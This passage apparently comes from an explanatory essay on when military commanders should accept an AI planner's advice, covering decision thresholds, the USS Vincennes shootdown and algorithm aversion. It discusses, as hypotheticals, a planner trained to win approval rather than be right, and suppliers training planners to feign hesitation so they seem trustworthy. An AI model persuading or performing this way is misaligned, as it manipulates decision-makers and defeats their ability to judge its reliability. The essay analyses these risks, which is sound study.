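| 80% | 73.6% | 78% |
| 50% | 64% | 51% |

After the hour of argument, the officers can no longer tell good advice from bad, but they make better decisions when the AI is right 80% of the time because they do almost everything it recommends. An army that ran the experiment only with its best AI planner might conclude that argument helps officers think. It would discover the problem when an update made the planner worse and the officers followed it just as readily.

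### Refusing a good plan because its defender is too good

A commander who has absorbed these warnings would usually be wrong to reject an AI planner's advice because it was argued well. If the planner picks the better of two sites 80% of the time, and winning the argument is no evidence either way, the site it recommends still has an 80% chance of being the better one. A general who chooses the southern site because the planner argued too well for the northern one therefore has a 20% chance of being right.

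Even when the AI's win in an argument is evidence that the planner is wrong, it may be too weak to change her decision. In the earlier example, where she suspected that the AI's developers might have rewarded it for gaining approval, the northern site was still the better choice after the AI had won ten arguments in a row, provided that the two possible mistakes were equally bad.

They may not be. Let p be the probability that the northern site is better, N the cost of choosing it wrongly and S the cost of choosing the southern site wrongly. She should cross in the north if

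p > N / (N + S)

If a failed northern crossing would be three times as bad as a needless southern one, p has to exceed 75% for her to go north, so she should still go at 80% but not at 70%. Her doubts about the planner's training could reasonably change her decision if they lower p below that threshold.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own judgement. The system gave no arguments for its identification, so the case shows only the harm that can result from rejecting correct machine advice.

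Most wrongful refusals would be harder to notice. If the general crosses in the south and loses 300 soldiers, nobody will know that she would have lost 50 in the north. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If commanders see the staff's plan as normal and the planner's as a gamble, they will have a personal reason to refuse the planner too often.

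Early failures could make this worse. *Algorithm aversion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises an argument by the researchers Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people judge imperfect algorithms more harshly than imperfect humans, and make worse decisions as a result. A planner that is right 80% of the time has about a 26% chance of being wrong at least twice in its first five recommendations. A headquarters that dropped any planner after two mistakes would quite often discard a good one, and might go back to a staff that was right only 60% of the time.

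Distrusting eloquent AI planners would not work for long in any case. If commanders began to reject planners that won every argument, suppliers who trained their planners to get advice accepted would soon produce ones that hesitated, conceded minor points to the engineer and occasionally lost. The general would find such a planner easier to trust, but she would know no more than before about whether it had picked the right site.
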